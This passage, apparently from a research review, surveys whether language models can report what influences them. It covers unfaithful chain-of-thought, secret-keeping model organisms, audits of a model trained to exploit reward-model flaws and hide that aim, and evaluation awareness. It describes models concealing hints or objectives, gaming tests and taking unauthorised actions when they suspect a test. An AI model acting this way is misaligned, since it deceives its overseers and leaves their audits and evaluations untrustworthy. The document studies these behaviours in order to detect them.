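All four groups should have the same opportunity to reason. If the choosing copies answer immediately while the reporting copies can write out calculations first, the reports will look better for that reason alone. The researchers could also delete a large loss from the saved record, adjust the running total, and see whether the choices and reports both change. If the choices changed but the reports didn't, this would be stronger evidence of a dissociation than the 1997 experiment provided.

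A capable model that can see the whole record would probably pass both tests, so there would be no gap between what it does and what it says. Gaps are more likely when a model has to report something about itself, such as what influenced an answer or how training has changed its behaviour.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and researchers can check whether it mentions something that affected the answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint pointing to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

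*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the earlier work. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that hints of this kind changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer, on average, than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

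Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with published parameters, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on model family and training method than on size. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the literature as showing that reasoning models acknowledge such influences more often than other models, but far from always.

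These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three methods on the same 10,276 cases. A search for set phrases found an acknowledgement in 74.4 per cent. Adding a panel of language models to judge the remaining cases raised this to 82.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a separate judge, gave 69.7 per cent. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the phrase search and panel together, but seventh by Claude Sonnet 4's judgements.

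The disagreement was greatest for hints about a professor's opinion, where the second method gave 97.3 per cent and the Claude judge 53.9 per cent. Reasoning that mentions the professor's opinion but argues for B on other grounds doesn't meet the Claude judge's criterion, which is that the hint be given as the reason for choosing B. It is reasonable to measure either mentions of a hint or statements that it was the reason for the choice, but only those statements report influence. The coding rules for the card players caused the same kind of problem, changing the point at which players were counted as having knowledge by dozens of cards.

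That distinction also affects what kind of knowledge is missing. A model could probably repeat the hint if asked, since it is in the prompt, but may not report that the hint changed its answer. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers could see where the stockings lay but denied that position had affected their choice.

### Brevity, inability or unwillingness

A model may leave out a hint because it is being brief, because it can't tell that the hint mattered, or because training has made it less likely to admit such things. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) helps with the first possibility by looking separately at the reasoning and the final answer. In 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted wrong answer, hint-related words appeared as follows:

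| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Both reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Much of the 55.4 per cent may reflect brevity rather than concealment. In most of the cases from the models with the largest gaps, the final answer was just a letter, and giving only a letter doesn't mean a model is hiding how it reached the answer. GPT-OSS-120B didn't mention a hint in any of its 819 answers, but of the 452 that followed a hint about the grading system, 447 were just a letter.

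The word search may also exaggerate the gap, because it counted words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily turn up by accident in thousands of words of reasoning but not in a one-letter answer. But Young found a few cases that look more deliberate, including a note in GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning that it would not explicitly call option D false "to avoid confusion". Young takes this as evidence of planned suppression. The note is at least a plan to leave something out, though the stated motive is clarity.

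An invented reason is stronger evidence than a missing one that a model's explanation doesn't match its reasoning, because an omission may only reflect brevity. On a medical question, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning supported option B, but its answer defended the hinted option D with a mechanism that had not appeared in the reasoning. This doesn't prove that the model intended to deceive, because a model that has to justify D may simply produce the most plausible argument for it.

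In some cases where the hint is mentioned nowhere, the model may have chosen the hinted answer by chance. The 10,276 cases in the scoring study come from about 30,000 runs with a hint. Suppose that adding any irrelevant sentence changed a model's answer 10 per cent of the time, and that the new answers were spread evenly over the other three options. About 1,000 runs would then switch to the hinted answer by chance, nearly as many as the 1,236 cases with no mention in either place. The 10 per cent is illustrative, but researchers could measure the real figure by adding a neutral sentence of the same length as the hint.

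Researchers can test whether a model is unable to mention a hint by sampling many responses. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, generated 128 responses to each question and calculated the probability that at least one of several hint-following responses would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this probability reached almost 90 per cent with 16 responses for a small Gemma model, but stayed below 50 per cent for two Llama models. Sampling more responses barely raised the probability for hints hidden in formatting or metadata.

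Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. The Gemma result suggests that the model can mention the professor. But if each response had only a 13 per cent chance of doing so, at least one of 16 responses would mention the professor about 89 per cent of the time. A model can therefore score highly over many tries even if most of its responses leave out the hint. Where more tries don't help, the model may be unable to report the hint, or may have a strong trained tendency not to.

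They also replaced the reasoning with three dots, and the answer often changed, even though the reasoning had not mentioned the hint. So written reasoning can contribute to an answer without fully explaining it.

Researchers can also separate the explanations by varying how embarrassing the influence is. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. If the model were concealing disreputable influences, we would expect it to acknowledge harmful hints less often than helpful ones. Perhaps it does not mention helpful hints because they agree with its own solution.

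### Asking the model directly

The hint experiments mostly look at what a model volunteers, so they share the weakness of "Tell me all you know". *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used a specific question. The researchers had three models list, for example, the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. The models nearly always included Einstein. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that gave a reason to leave him out. An extreme reason expressed hatred of humans, while a plausible one was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. Afterwards they asked the model why Einstein was missing.

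| Model | Left the item out (extreme reason) | Disclosed the extreme reason | Left the item out (plausible reason) | Disclosed the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2% | 1.0% | 86.1% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.6% | 5.1% | 56.4% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.9% | 17.9% | 92.9% | 70.9% |

These disclosure rates are probably too low. An answer counted only if it repeated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. Hao and colleagues also describe asking the follow-up question in all 30,000 cases, which would include those where the model still named Einstein and so had nothing to disclose. If the totals include those cases, removing them could raise DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate to as much as 63 per cent for the plausible reason, but only to about 7 per cent for the extreme one.

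The most interesting result is the difference between the two kinds of reason. Both were sentences in the same place in Qwen3-235B's reasoning, so it is hard to see why the model would have access to only one. Reluctance to repeat something hateful, presumably learned in training, explains the difference better than an inability to report it.

Guessing could explain some of these disclosures, though. A model that retained nothing of the inserted sentence might still suggest that Coca-Cola was missing because of worries about sugar, which was one of the plausible reasons, but it probably wouldn't guess that it hated humans. Researchers could check this by showing a fresh copy the same list without the inserted reason and asking why Coca-Cola was missing. The disclosures would be evidence that the model was reporting what had happened only if it gave the inserted reason more often than the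 fresh copy did.

### Describing a pattern learned in training

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to make a certain kind of choice. The models could then describe that tendency, though they had not been trained to describe it.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated this with a version of Google's Gemma model. They trained it to choose risky options, such as an even chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. Then they asked it whether it preferred risk or safety, how it would rate its attitude to risk from 0 to 100, and how they had trained it to choose between lotteries. All the answers they scored fitted the trained behaviour. So did 82 to 85 per cent of the answers from a model trained to write insecure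 code, and 56 to 72 per cent of those from models trained to make a user say a secret word.

These questions are specific enough to give a model a fair chance of reporting the pattern, but they may be too easy. A model that training has pushed towards risk in general might answer "risk" to almost any question offering risk or safety, without representing anything about its own choices. Similarly, a model trained to steer people towards the word "ring" may pick "ring" from a list just because training made that word more likely.

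Bozoukov and colleagues found a mechanism that fits this explanation. They reproduced the effect by adding a single fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to the model's activations. One push towards risk could produce both the choices and the descriptions, like the single store of knowledge behind choices and reports in the earlier example. Vectors from the insecure-code training produced the risk description only about 11 per cent of the time, so the effect isn't a general push towards admitting anything.

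This doesn't rule out self-knowledge, since a model might detect the push and report it. Better controls would change who or what the question is about. Researchers could ask the fine-tuned model what a cautious accountant would choose, or how another AI model would rate its own attitude to risk. If those answers also moved towards risk, general association would be enough to explain the model's reports about itself. For the secret word, researchers could ask the model which word the user should avoid.

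*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) notes that models' descriptions of their own learned behaviour get weaker when the behaviour appears only after a trigger, such as a particular phrase. If the question doesn't include the phrase, the influence that produces the behaviour may be absent too. Researchers should therefore ask both with and without the trigger before deciding that a model can't describe the behaviour.

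### Is the description about this model?

General association can also take the form of knowledge about AI assistants. Asked whether it would abandon a correct answer under pressure, a model may describe what assistants usually do, or what they ought to do. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this on 12 models and nine sets of behavioural tests. They measured how often each model behaved a certain way in different situations, then correlated these rates with several kinds of prediction:

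| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model describes itself, given a general description | 0.04 |
| The model describes capable AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model describes itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model describes AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models describe themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
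| The measured behaviour of other models, with no self-reports | 0.53 |

Asking models about themselves predicted their behaviour no better than asking them about AI in general, and the answers were more flattering. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Larger models predicted AI behaviour better but showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge.

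The 0.35 in the table slightly disadvantages self-description, because averaging several models' answers removes noise that a single answer still contains. A fairer test compares how well one model's answers fit its own behaviour with how well they fit other models' behaviour, and the advantage for its own was only 0.02.

A test of self-knowledge also needs models that behave differently from each other. On academic questions, models found nearly the same subjects hard, so there was little individual behaviour for them to know about. They differed most on a test of demographic bias and two tests of following policies while using tools. On the two policy tests, models' descriptions of themselves predicted their behaviour better than their descriptions of AI in general (0.11 against −0.09, and 0.22 against 0.02). But other models' self-descriptions predicted it about as well or better (0.24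 and 0.21), so the advantage doesn't look like special access.

These results don't contradict the risky-choice experiments. An ordinary assistant would probably describe itself as fairly cautious, so a fine-tuned model that calls itself risky isn't just repeating a general description of assistants. Blandfort and Pawar's comparison and the accountant question rule out different shortcuts, and a convincing case for self-knowledge would have to rule out both.

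The best evidence of special access comes from models trained to predict themselves. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that such models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data did, and that their predictions shifted when researchers altered that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar got less encouraging results. Training a model on its own record improved some narrow predictions but also changed its behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before the training. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that this kind of training shows what self-reports researchers can induce. It may install a new skill rather than reveal an existing one.

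Training can also produce false reports, for instance when developers teach a model to deny a fact it still uses. Asking fresh copies or sampling more answers may not help, because the model may have learned to deny the fact every time.

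## Recovering knowledge that a model uses but denies

If training has taught a model to deny a fact every time it is asked, a researcher may still be able to infer the fact from the model's behaviour, get the model to reveal it while continuing a text that someone else began, or read it from the activations. Researchers have mostly tried these methods on models whose secrets they planted themselves. That lets them score the methods, but it also makes the task easier than the original problem, where nobody may know the answer.

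### The guarded diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out that problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the camera's images so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best to human judges.

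Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief tamper with the camera and then take the diamond, so that the video still shows a diamond. But the predictor can predict that video correctly only if its calculations somehow reflect the tampering. If people could ask it whether the diamond is still there, and get an answer based on those calculations, they could reject that sequence of actions.

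The obvious approach is to train another part of the system, the reporter, to answer such questions. People would label scenarios simple enough for them to understand and hope that the reporter also answers honestly about harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result:

- **The direct translator** converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms and answers from that.
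- **The human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever people understand what happened. When the thief has tampered with the camera undetectably, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is there. Human labelling mistakes would make training favour the human simulator, even though it is no help against such tampering. If people label 1,000 scenarios and get one wrong, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, whereas the direct translator matches 999.

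Christiano and colleagues accept that training may not produce the human simulator. The predictor has already worked out what is going on, so translating that may be the most natural way to answer. But they want a training method for which nobody can describe a plausible failure, which is a very strict standard. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. For example, the predictor might store what is at every point in space but have no entry for "in the vault".

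The Iowa experimenters never had this problem, because they had written the payoff schedule and knew whether any answer was right. An experimenter who had seen only the first eight cards of deck B, all wins, could wrongly conclude that B is a good deck. If he then paid players for answers he thought were correct, a player who had turned the ninth card and lost $1,250 would earn more by repeating that mistake.

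### Models trained to keep a secret

A model organism, an AI model that researchers deliberately train to have a known property, gives the experimenter the payoff schedule back. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of them:

| Family | What the model uses | How it uses it | What it does when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | A word such as "gold", which never appears in its training data | Gives hints in a guessing game | Refuses to say the word |
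| Hidden instruction | An instruction in the prompt, written in a standard code called Base64 | Follows it, for instance by answering in the style of a telegram | Does not reveal or decode it |
| User's gender | An assumption that the user is female (or, in another version, male) | Gives advice that fits | Says it has no such information |

Only the gender models deny anything, since a secret-word model admits that it has a secret word. A gender model's belief about the user's gender counts as latent knowledge, but it is more an assumption than knowledge, because the model treats every user as the same gender. A man who asks the "female" version how much iron he needs may get the figure for women.

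To check that the models had learned their secrets, the researchers gave them new tasks that required the information. The gender models, for example, answered 400 two-option questions about topics such as sex chromosomes. All three families did far better than the original models, and about as well as the original models did with the secret in the prompt.

A smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for. It had one guess at the word, one guess at the gender and five at the instruction. Another model scored each guess at the instruction for how close it came in meaning, and the best one counted. The auditor always saw a question and the model's response, and it usually also had the output of one of these techniques:

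- **Continuing an opening.** The researchers write the first words of the model's reply, as if it had already begun to disclose the secret, and the model continues. Alternatively, the model writes the user's next message, in case its training has tied secrecy only to the assistant's role.
- **Showing examples.** The prompt contains many conversations in which an assistant gives up its secrets.
- **Adding noise.** The researchers disturb the model's activations at random and let it answer.
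- **Reading internals.** The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into the words that the model would be likeliest to produce from them. A related method looks for the words whose stored representations are most similar to the activations. A sparse autoencoder separates the activations into many features, and the auditor gets either a description of each active feature or the words closest to it.

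These are the auditor's scores when the question was a direct request for the secret. The figures for the instruction are similarity scores, and the others are percentages of correct guesses.

| What the auditor received besides the question | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The response only (baseline) | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| The model's continuation of its own reply | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
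| A user's message written by the model | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |
| A response after many examples of disclosure | 1.5 | 18.0 | 56.1 |
| A response with noise in the activations | 1.4 | 16.8 | 57.1 |
| Logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Words most similar to the activations | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Autoencoder feature descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| Autoencoder feature words | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |

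When the model continued an opening, it nearly always revealed the instruction and the gender. Continuations can mislead, because a model that has to complete a sentence about the user's gender will write something even if it doesn't know the answer. But these results average over female and male versions, so a model that always guessed the same gender would be right only half the time.

The secret word was much harder to get, apparently because training had suppressed that English word. When the researchers combined these openings with a request for the word in another language, the auditor did notably better. So the training seems to have blocked one way of expressing the secret without hiding the secret very deeply.

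### When the activations contain the secret

The techniques that read internals look weak in the table partly because of the questions used. A model can refuse to name its word without using the word in its calculations. When the researchers asked for hints instead, which do require the word, the auditor guessed it 84.0 per cent of the time with the logit lens and 42.1 per cent without it. On the same models, the logit lens method succeeded only 4 per cent of the time when the model didn't need the word. An auditor should therefore read activations during a task that requires the information, and should not conclude from a failed reading during a refusal that the information isn't there.

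As with skin conductance, it matters whether the signal reflects the secret itself or something that accompanies it. Cywiński and colleagues checked this well by applying the same techniques to the original models, which had no secrets, and giving the auditor the results. These results didn't help the auditor identify the gender, and they reduced its success with the word from 42 per cent to between 9 and 30 per cent, presumably by distracting it. The useful signal therefore came from the secret-keeping training and not from the wording of the questions. This doesn't show whether the signal influenced the model's behaviour. To test that, researchers could remove the signal for "female" and see whether the model stopped giving advice meant for women.

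An earlier draft of the paper made the internal techniques look unrealistically good at finding the word. The models had trained on little besides their secret, which biased their activations towards it. The researchers later added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. Another team could easily miss such a problem, because the techniques would appear to work.

### What the choices alone reveal

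The small auditor model could often guess the secret word from behaviour alone. Given only one hint, it was right 42 per cent of the time. It guessed the gender correctly only 52 per cent of the time, but the researchers had deliberately used questions in which gender rarely matters, such as how to sit at a desk.

A better question would have made the gender easy to infer. One of the training examples asks how much iron the user needs each day, and the answer is 18 mg for most women and 8 mg for most men. Suppose each version of the model gives the figure for the gender it assumes 95 per cent of the time. One answer of 18 mg then raises the probability that the model assumes a female user from 50 to 95 per cent, and an equally reliable answer pointing the same way on a second, independent question raises it to 99.7 per cent. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary conversation might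 uncover these secrets, so their models don't show that special techniques are necessary.

However, the auditor has to think of asking about iron. This auditor knew that the secret was the user's gender. Without that clue, an auditor would have had to notice that the advice fitted women unusually well. Even then, the original model might also give the figure for women, perhaps because women ask about iron more often, so the auditor would need its answers as a baseline, like the scores of a random card player.

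### Looking for truth without labels

Neither clever questions nor planted secrets help when people don't know the right answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid the need for one. They turned each yes-no question into two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No", and trained a probe to give each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. The probe never saw which answer was right. It learned only to minimise

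[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term stops the probe from giving both a probability of 0.5. The total is 0.01 if p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.1, but 0.25 if both are 0.5.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time and the models' own answers 67.2 per cent. A probe trained on the right answers reached 83.7 per cent. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions in the prompt to mislead the models. One model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy on it went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. That model seemed to still have knowledge that its false answers didn't reflect, although the prompts didn't mislead most of the models.

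A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that this formula isn't specific to truth. For any feature a question might have, such as containing the word "banana", let h be 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. A probe that sets p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h always has a total of zero, the best possible, so the formula can't favour a probe for truth over one for the word "banana".

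The proof doesn't show what a probe will find in practice, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They took prompts asking whether a film review was positive and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, and many of them identified the added word perfectly. In another experiment, the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted what she thought of the film. Sometimes they did so even when the prompt described only her general views. With one set of texts, almost half the probes learned her opinion, though the probes differed only in their random starting values.

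The Alice result matters more than the random-word result. A probe that detects Alice's opinion has the same fault as the human simulator, because it finds what somebody believes rather than what the model has worked out. Labels can reduce this problem, but only on questions that people can answer, so the difficulty with the diamond remains.

### Right answers that a model doesn't give

When answers are labelled right or wrong, researchers can at least measure whether a model's activations contain more knowledge than its answers show. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For each question, the researchers pair every right answer with every wrong one and count the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly. They calculate this share using scores based on the model's outputs, and also using scores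 from a probe of its activations. If the probe ranks the answers better than any output-based score does, the model has hidden knowledge by this definition.

They give the example of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", and four wrong ones, so there were eight pairs:

| How the answers were scored | Pairs in the right order |
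|---|---|
| The model's probability of producing the answer | 3 of 8 |
| The model's probability of calling the answer true when asked | 5 of 8 |
| The probe | 8 of 8 |

The probe scored an average of 40 per cent higher than the best output-based method across about 1,700 questions and three models. This is a relative increase, such as from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap was 57 per cent for Google's Gemma and 14 per cent for Meta's Llama.

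On 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 of a model's answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the right answer to the list. The probe ranked it above every wrong answer in 9 per cent of all questions, or about one in six of those where all 1,000 answers had been wrong. With only four different wrong answers, as in the Volvo example, a random ranking would put the right answer first one time in five. Luck matters much less if the lists are long, as they probably are when the model has to name an author or someone's spouse. Luck also can't explain the average gap across all pairs.

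The comparison also favours the probe a little, because the probe learned from labelled answers to other questions, whereas the model judged each answer without such training. Showing the model some labelled examples first would be fairer. Even without examples, asking the model to judge an answer recovered much of what it failed to produce, just as card players could rate decks they hadn't mentioned.

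This hidden knowledge differs from a planted secret because the model isn't using it. The model gives the wrong answer, so neither its choices nor its reports show the fact, and nothing suggests that it is concealing the fact. Gekhman and colleagues compare the state to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. When they used the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers, accuracy rose from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent, so the information is useful, although in that experiment the researchers used it rather than the model.

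### Training a model to read another model

A simple probe can detect only what it was trained to detect. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. They inserted the activations into a prompt, as if they were words, and asked, for example, what the secret word was. They trained the oracle on about a million examples, none of which came from a model with a secret. In these examples, the oracle answered questions about a model's instructions, classified texts, and predicted the words that came before or after the activations.

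On the secret-keeping models, the oracle found the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading internals, so the word must have been present in the activations more often than the logit lens had suggested. On the hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method, but having the model write the user's message scored 97 per cent.

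An oracle can also write a fluent answer without reading anything. According to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the usual objection to such methods is text inversion, in which the reader reconstructs the nearby text and answers from that. In a control the paper describes, three models with different secret words processed the same text. The reader gave three different answers, so the difference had to come from the models.

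That control works for planted secrets, but most activations reflect text that an auditor could read anyway. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that reading activations can work better than reading the transcript only where the activations contain something that can't be derived from the input, such as a secret from fine-tuning. It also found that the explanations drew on the processing of the model reading the activations, not that of the model under study.

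Each autoencoder in both papers consists of two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards a close match, so it needs no labeled data. But *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the descriptions include false claims about the text the model was processing, and that further training doesn't make these rarer. A description only has to help rebuild the activation, and a partly false one may do that well enough.

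To find out when to trust such a reader, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence about the secret word. If the auditor could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one worked best. If not, the best guide was how often 20 sampled answers agreed. Scoring a list is like asking card players to rate each deck, and it has the same limitation, because the auditor has to know which possibilities to include.

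Extra training on the secrets doesn't necessarily help. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), oracles trained on activations from secret-keeping models could develop blind spots for the concepts they were supposed to find. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes a method without such training that did as well as a fine-tuned reader on the secret word and better on the user's gender. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, reports that recent studies found severe and widespread failures in existing readers. For now, the readers' answers are better treated as leads to check than as findings.

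### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

A model may conceal what it is trying to do, as well as a single fact such as a secret word. In 2025, Anthropic had four teams of people investigate a model that its researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The researchers had also trained the model to conceal this objective.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a public version, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained a Llama model on invented documents describing 52 such flaws, for instance that reward models give higher scores to answers that end with a film recommendation. Then they rewarded the model for exploiting most of the flaws, and it began to exploit the others as well. This suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of habits,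 though the documents had described every flaw.

Before the last stage of training, the model would attribute its film recommendations to a flaw in reward models. After the researchers trained it not to admit this, it almost never did. It also stopped disclosing the objective when the researchers used the technique of having it write the user's messages. This technique had revealed information about the flaws in 1.2 per cent of samples from Anthropic's original model, and had identified the gender in the secret-keeping models 98 per cent of the time. Its success evidently depends heavily on how researchers train the model to conceal information.

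Sheshadri and colleagues examined the model's internals and found an autoencoder feature that was active whenever the model exploited a flaw and also when it processed the invented documents. In the original Llama model, however, that feature responded mainly to chemistry and technology. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team that didn't.

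In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents repeated the audit of the original model. A single agent found the objective 13 per cent of the time, and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many agents and combining their findings raised this to 42 per cent. Success depended on interpretability tools and a search of the training data. The search may have made the task much easier, and outside auditors rarely have access to a developer's training data. Anthropic also used the same audit to develop and test the agents, which may have inflated the results.

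A larger comparison favoured techniques that need no access to internals. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalties, and gave an AI investigator 13 different sets of tools. The investigator found the behaviour about 37 per cent of the time with conversation alone, and more than half the time with the best tools, which had a helper model write many varied openings for the target to continue. Activation oracles were the best of the internal methods. On one group of models with a hidden opposition to AI regulation, they raised the investigator's success rate from 0 to 88 per cent.

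The investigator could submit up to ten guesses and succeeded if one was correct. That is reasonable for comparing tools, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model could have ten suspicions and no way to look up which was right. Some tools also produced good evidence that the investigator ignored or misread. Whatever the behaviour, models that had learned it from documents were much easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations.

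### Knowledge that nobody planted

Models with planted secrets may therefore be a poor guide to models that acquire and conceal knowledge in ordinary training. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found a more natural case in Chinese models trained to censor political topics. These models often refuse to answer or give false answers when asked about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs. Occasionally they answer correctly, which is good evidence that they have the knowledge.

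The researchers picked 90 questions that a Qwen model had answered especially badly and tried many of the same techniques on two Qwen models. The results differed in important ways from those with planted secrets:

| Technique | Models with planted secrets | Censored models |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing the model's own reply | Very effective, except for the secret word | Revealed more true facts |
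| Having the model write the user's message | The most effective | Less honest than the baseline |
| Filling the prompt with examples | Little effect | Among the most effective |
| Sparse autoencoders | Often helpful, especially for gender | No good evidence that they helped |

Fine-tuning the smaller Qwen model on honest answers about unrelated topics produced the biggest gain. Across ten responses to each question, the model gave 73 per cent of the relevant facts, up from 26 per cent. The new facts must have come from the model itself, because the training data contained nothing about the censored topics. But the honest answers may not explain the whole gain, since fine-tuning on ordinary conversations also helped. Filling the prompt with random questions and answers made the models more truthful too. These methods may work partly by disrupting the censorship.

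The censored models were also almost as good as an uncensored model at judging their own false answers when the researchers presented those answers as another model's work. But when the researchers asked the smaller model directly whether its last response contained inaccuracies, it confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. It could evidently recognise the falsehoods, so the problem was how it responded to questions about itself.

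Probes also transferred to the censored answers. The researchers had trained them on pairs in which the same statement, such as one about blue whales, followed an instruction to be accurate in one case and inaccurate in the other. The questions about censored topics contained no such instruction, so probes that had learned to detect an instruction to deceive instead of falsehood would be unlikely to work on them. For the smaller model, the probes were nearly as accurate as the model's own classifications of the answers.

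Two of the techniques, filling the prompt with examples and having the model continue a text outside the usual chat format, also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. This is encouraging, but political censorship may be unusually easy to get around because the models learned about these events from ordinary text before developers trained them to avoid the subject. A model that developed its own reasons to conceal something might do so more consistently.

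Even here, the researchers could look up the truth. They took their list of facts from an uncensored model and had another model check it, which would be impossible if only the model under study knew the answer. Researchers could get closer to the problem of the diamond by asking questions that nobody can answer yet but everyone will be able to answer later, such as how a running experiment will turn out. They could record the answers each technique extracts from the model now and score them when the result comes in. They would also have to compare those answers with the predictions of well-informed people, because a technique that only recovers what a person would believe should do no better than those people.

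## Judging whether a model knows that it is being tested

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether it is in training, testing or real use. Evaluation awareness is the part that concerns whether the current interaction is a test. Researchers know whether they are running a test, so they can check the model's belief about it, unlike answers that only the model knows. It is harder to find out whether the model had any such belief before someone asked, and whether the belief changed what it did.

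### Why an unreported suspicion matters

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when facing a difficult or impossible task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. A critical post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, calls the test a honeypot, meaning a deliberate temptation. OpenAI took some very hard hacking problems, in which a model proves its success by finding a secret string, and put a second string in the software that runs the test.

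Astra may have left the second string alone because it respects limits, or because it recognised the trap. If any model that recognises the trap avoids it, a trustworthy model and an untrustworthy one will both score zero, so the score can't distinguish them. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, reached a similar view of its own tests of Astra. According to the online publication Transformer, Apollo said Astra showed evaluation awareness so often that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment.

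OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges this limitation and also reports some evidence that is harder to dismiss. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Ordinary coding tasks probably give a model less reason to suspect a trap. The improvement was also much smaller than the honeypot test's fall from 48 per cent to zero, as one would expect if recognising the trap had contributed to that fall. But the two tests cover different behaviour, so this comparison is only suggestive.

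A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which the model seemed to think that its environment was fake and that it had been given a chance to do something unauthorised, and then did it. Researchers therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that a model always behaves somewhat worse in real use than in tests.

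### Asking models to tell tests from real use

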